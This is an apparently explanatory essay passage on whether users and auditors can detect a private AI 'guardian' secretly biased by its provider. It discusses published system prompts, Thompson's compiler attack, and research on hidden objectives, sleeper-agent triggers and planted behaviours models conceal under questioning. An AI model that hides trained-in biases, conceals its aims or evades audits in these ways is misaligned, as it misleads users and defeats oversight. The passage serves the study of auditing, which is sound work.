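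The provider of a private guardian could add the instruction "Check the sources of messages that criticize us a little more strictly." A customer who received a newspaper's investigation of the provider would then see a note that two of the article's sources are anonymous. The note would be true, and a careful reader might be grateful for it. But the customer wouldn't see that the guardian had let through an article about a competitor with equally weak sourcing and added no note. If her friend's guardian didn't add the note to the investigation, both of them could attribute the difference to personalization.

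Ordinary disagreement would hide such a change even in public data. With 188 posts, Grok's 57.9% agreement with fact-checkers has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. If an owner reversed one verdict in twenty, choosing only verdicts that had matched the fact-checkers', agreement would fall by 5 points, which is within that margin. Asking a second assistant is of limited help, because Grok and Perplexity flatly contradict each other on about one post in seven even when nobody has tampered with either.

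Users of private guardians could recover some of what X's users already have by pooling verdicts on messages that many people receive. For example, if an insurer sends the same renewal email to thousands of customers, those customers could let an independent group collect their guardians' comments on it. The group could then check whether the comments changed after an update, or differed between kinds of customer, without reading anyone's personal mail. This wouldn't work for messages that a sender's AI writes for one reader, and those are the messages people most want a guardian for.

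### Publishing the system prompt

When a company publishes its prompt, reporters can quote instructions that would otherwise be secret. The company also has to state its policy in words it is willing to defend, and a version history shows when it made each change.

But readers need to know that the published prompt is the one in use. The missing sentence Willison reported shows that the two can differ without anyone lying, since xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand. He suggested that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use. xAI still listed its prompts on GitHub in October 2025, but the following April Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company that published the prompts of its chat products, so he apparently no longer counted xAI. Attestation could prove which prompt a server had loaded, if the provider built it in.

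A guardian's full instructions would also include notes on its user, documents it has retrieved, and perhaps rules for her country or price plan. The provider can publish the template but not the full instructions, which are private and differ for each user. It could let each user read her own instructions, but only she could then notice a line that applied to her alone, and she would need to understand what it did.

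Reading a prompt closely may not reveal behaviour that comes from the weights, such as Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. People who read Grok 4's prompt would have found nothing to object to.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, why inspecting the visible part of a system isn't enough. His example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code that computers run. The attack goes like this:

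1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. The source code of the password program stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the trick.
2. He adds a second change. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both changes into the result.
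3. He translates this source once and installs the resulting machine code as the official compiler.
4. He deletes both changes from the source.

All the source code is now clean, including the compiler's. But the installed compiler still adds the secret password, and it passes the trick on to every compiler built with it. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not write entirely yourself.

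A system prompt resembles the source code of the password program. People can read it, but the model's weights determine how the model applies it. A model could be trained to favor one insurer slightly, and that bias would affect how it carried out the published instruction "treat all companies equally". The weights are harder to read than machine code, which a patient expert can follow one step at a time.

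The second half of Thompson's trick also has a counterpart, because companies use existing models to write and grade the training data for new ones. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls, though the researchers had filtered the data and anyone inspecting it would have found only numbers. The preference carried over only when both models had started from the same base model, as successive versions of a guardian might.

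David A. Wheeler showed in the 2000s how programmers can detect Thompson's attack. They translate the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to translate the source again, and compare the output with the suspect machine code bit by bit. If the two differ, something is wrong. This works because translation is exact, so the same source should always produce the same program. Nobody can check a guardian this way by having another company train it, because two companies would never produce the same weights, even if both were honest.

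### Whether auditors can find a trained-in bias

The remaining option is to examine the finished model. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). AI companies train models partly with programs that score their answers. The researchers taught a model that these programs give higher scores to answers with certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes, and trained it to include those features and not to admit doing so. Then they asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not discover it.

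A guardian's user is in the same position as the fourth team, and so is a journalist or consumer group working without the provider's help. They would also start with less information, because all four teams knew there was something to find.

Later work is somewhat more encouraging about testing from outside. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that put many varied questions to the model, and tools that examine the model's internals helped less. But its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The investigator did worse when they had taught the model by example and then trained it more thoroughly not to reveal the behaviour under questioning, and a provider that wanted to hide a bias could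 use the same methods.

A bias that appears only in certain circumstances is harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained a model against inputs they had found to set it off, the model sometimes just learned to recognize its trigger more precisely.

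A guardian's trigger might be the combination of a particular insurer, a renewal in the next ten days, and a customer over 70. With 1,000 companies, 50 situations and 20 kinds of customer, there are a million combinations, and an auditor who tries 10,000 of them covers 1%. She can do much better if she has grounds for suspicion, such as a list of the provider's business partners. Without such grounds, she needs what the three successful teams had, which only the provider can give her.

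Branwen's kind of guardian makes this even harder because it keeps learning from its user, so each user's guardian has its own weights, which change every day. An auditor could examine the model that all the guardians started from, but examining one user's guardian would require access to a model trained on that user's private messages. The findings would start to go out of date the next day.
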